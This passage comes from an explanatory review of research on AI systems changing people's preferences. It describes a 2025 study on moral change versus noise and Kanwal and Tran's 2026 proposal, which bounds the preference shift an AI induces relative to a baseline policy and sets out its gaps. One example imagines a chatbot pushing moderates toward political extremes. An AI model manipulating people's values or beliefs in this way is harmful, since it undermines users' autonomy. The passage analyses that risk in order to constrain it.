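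Later work has mostly made that judgment more explicit. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's answers about allocating donated kidneys vary over time. It argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in moral preference and perhaps ignore others, but leaves open how to tell them apart.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, replace the penalty with a limit. If θ_t stands for a person's preferences at time t, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for a baseline policy, the induced shift is

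$$\Delta(t)=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where d is some measure of distance. One limit applies to Δ at every step and another to its total over time, so an AI can't buy extra influence with better performance, as it can under a penalty. A separate rule says that the AI shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate. The baseline can vary with the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor, whom we *expect* to change what students care about.

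Kanwal and Tran haven't tested the proposal, and they leave the baseline, the distance and the size of the limits open. The formula also compares average preferences, so it can miss changes that cancel out. For example, if a chatbot is equally likely to push a moderate to either political extreme, the average doesn't change and Δ is zero. A baseline of no intervention protects whatever would have happened anyway, which Kanwal and Tran acknowledge is the wrong standard for someone with an addiction.
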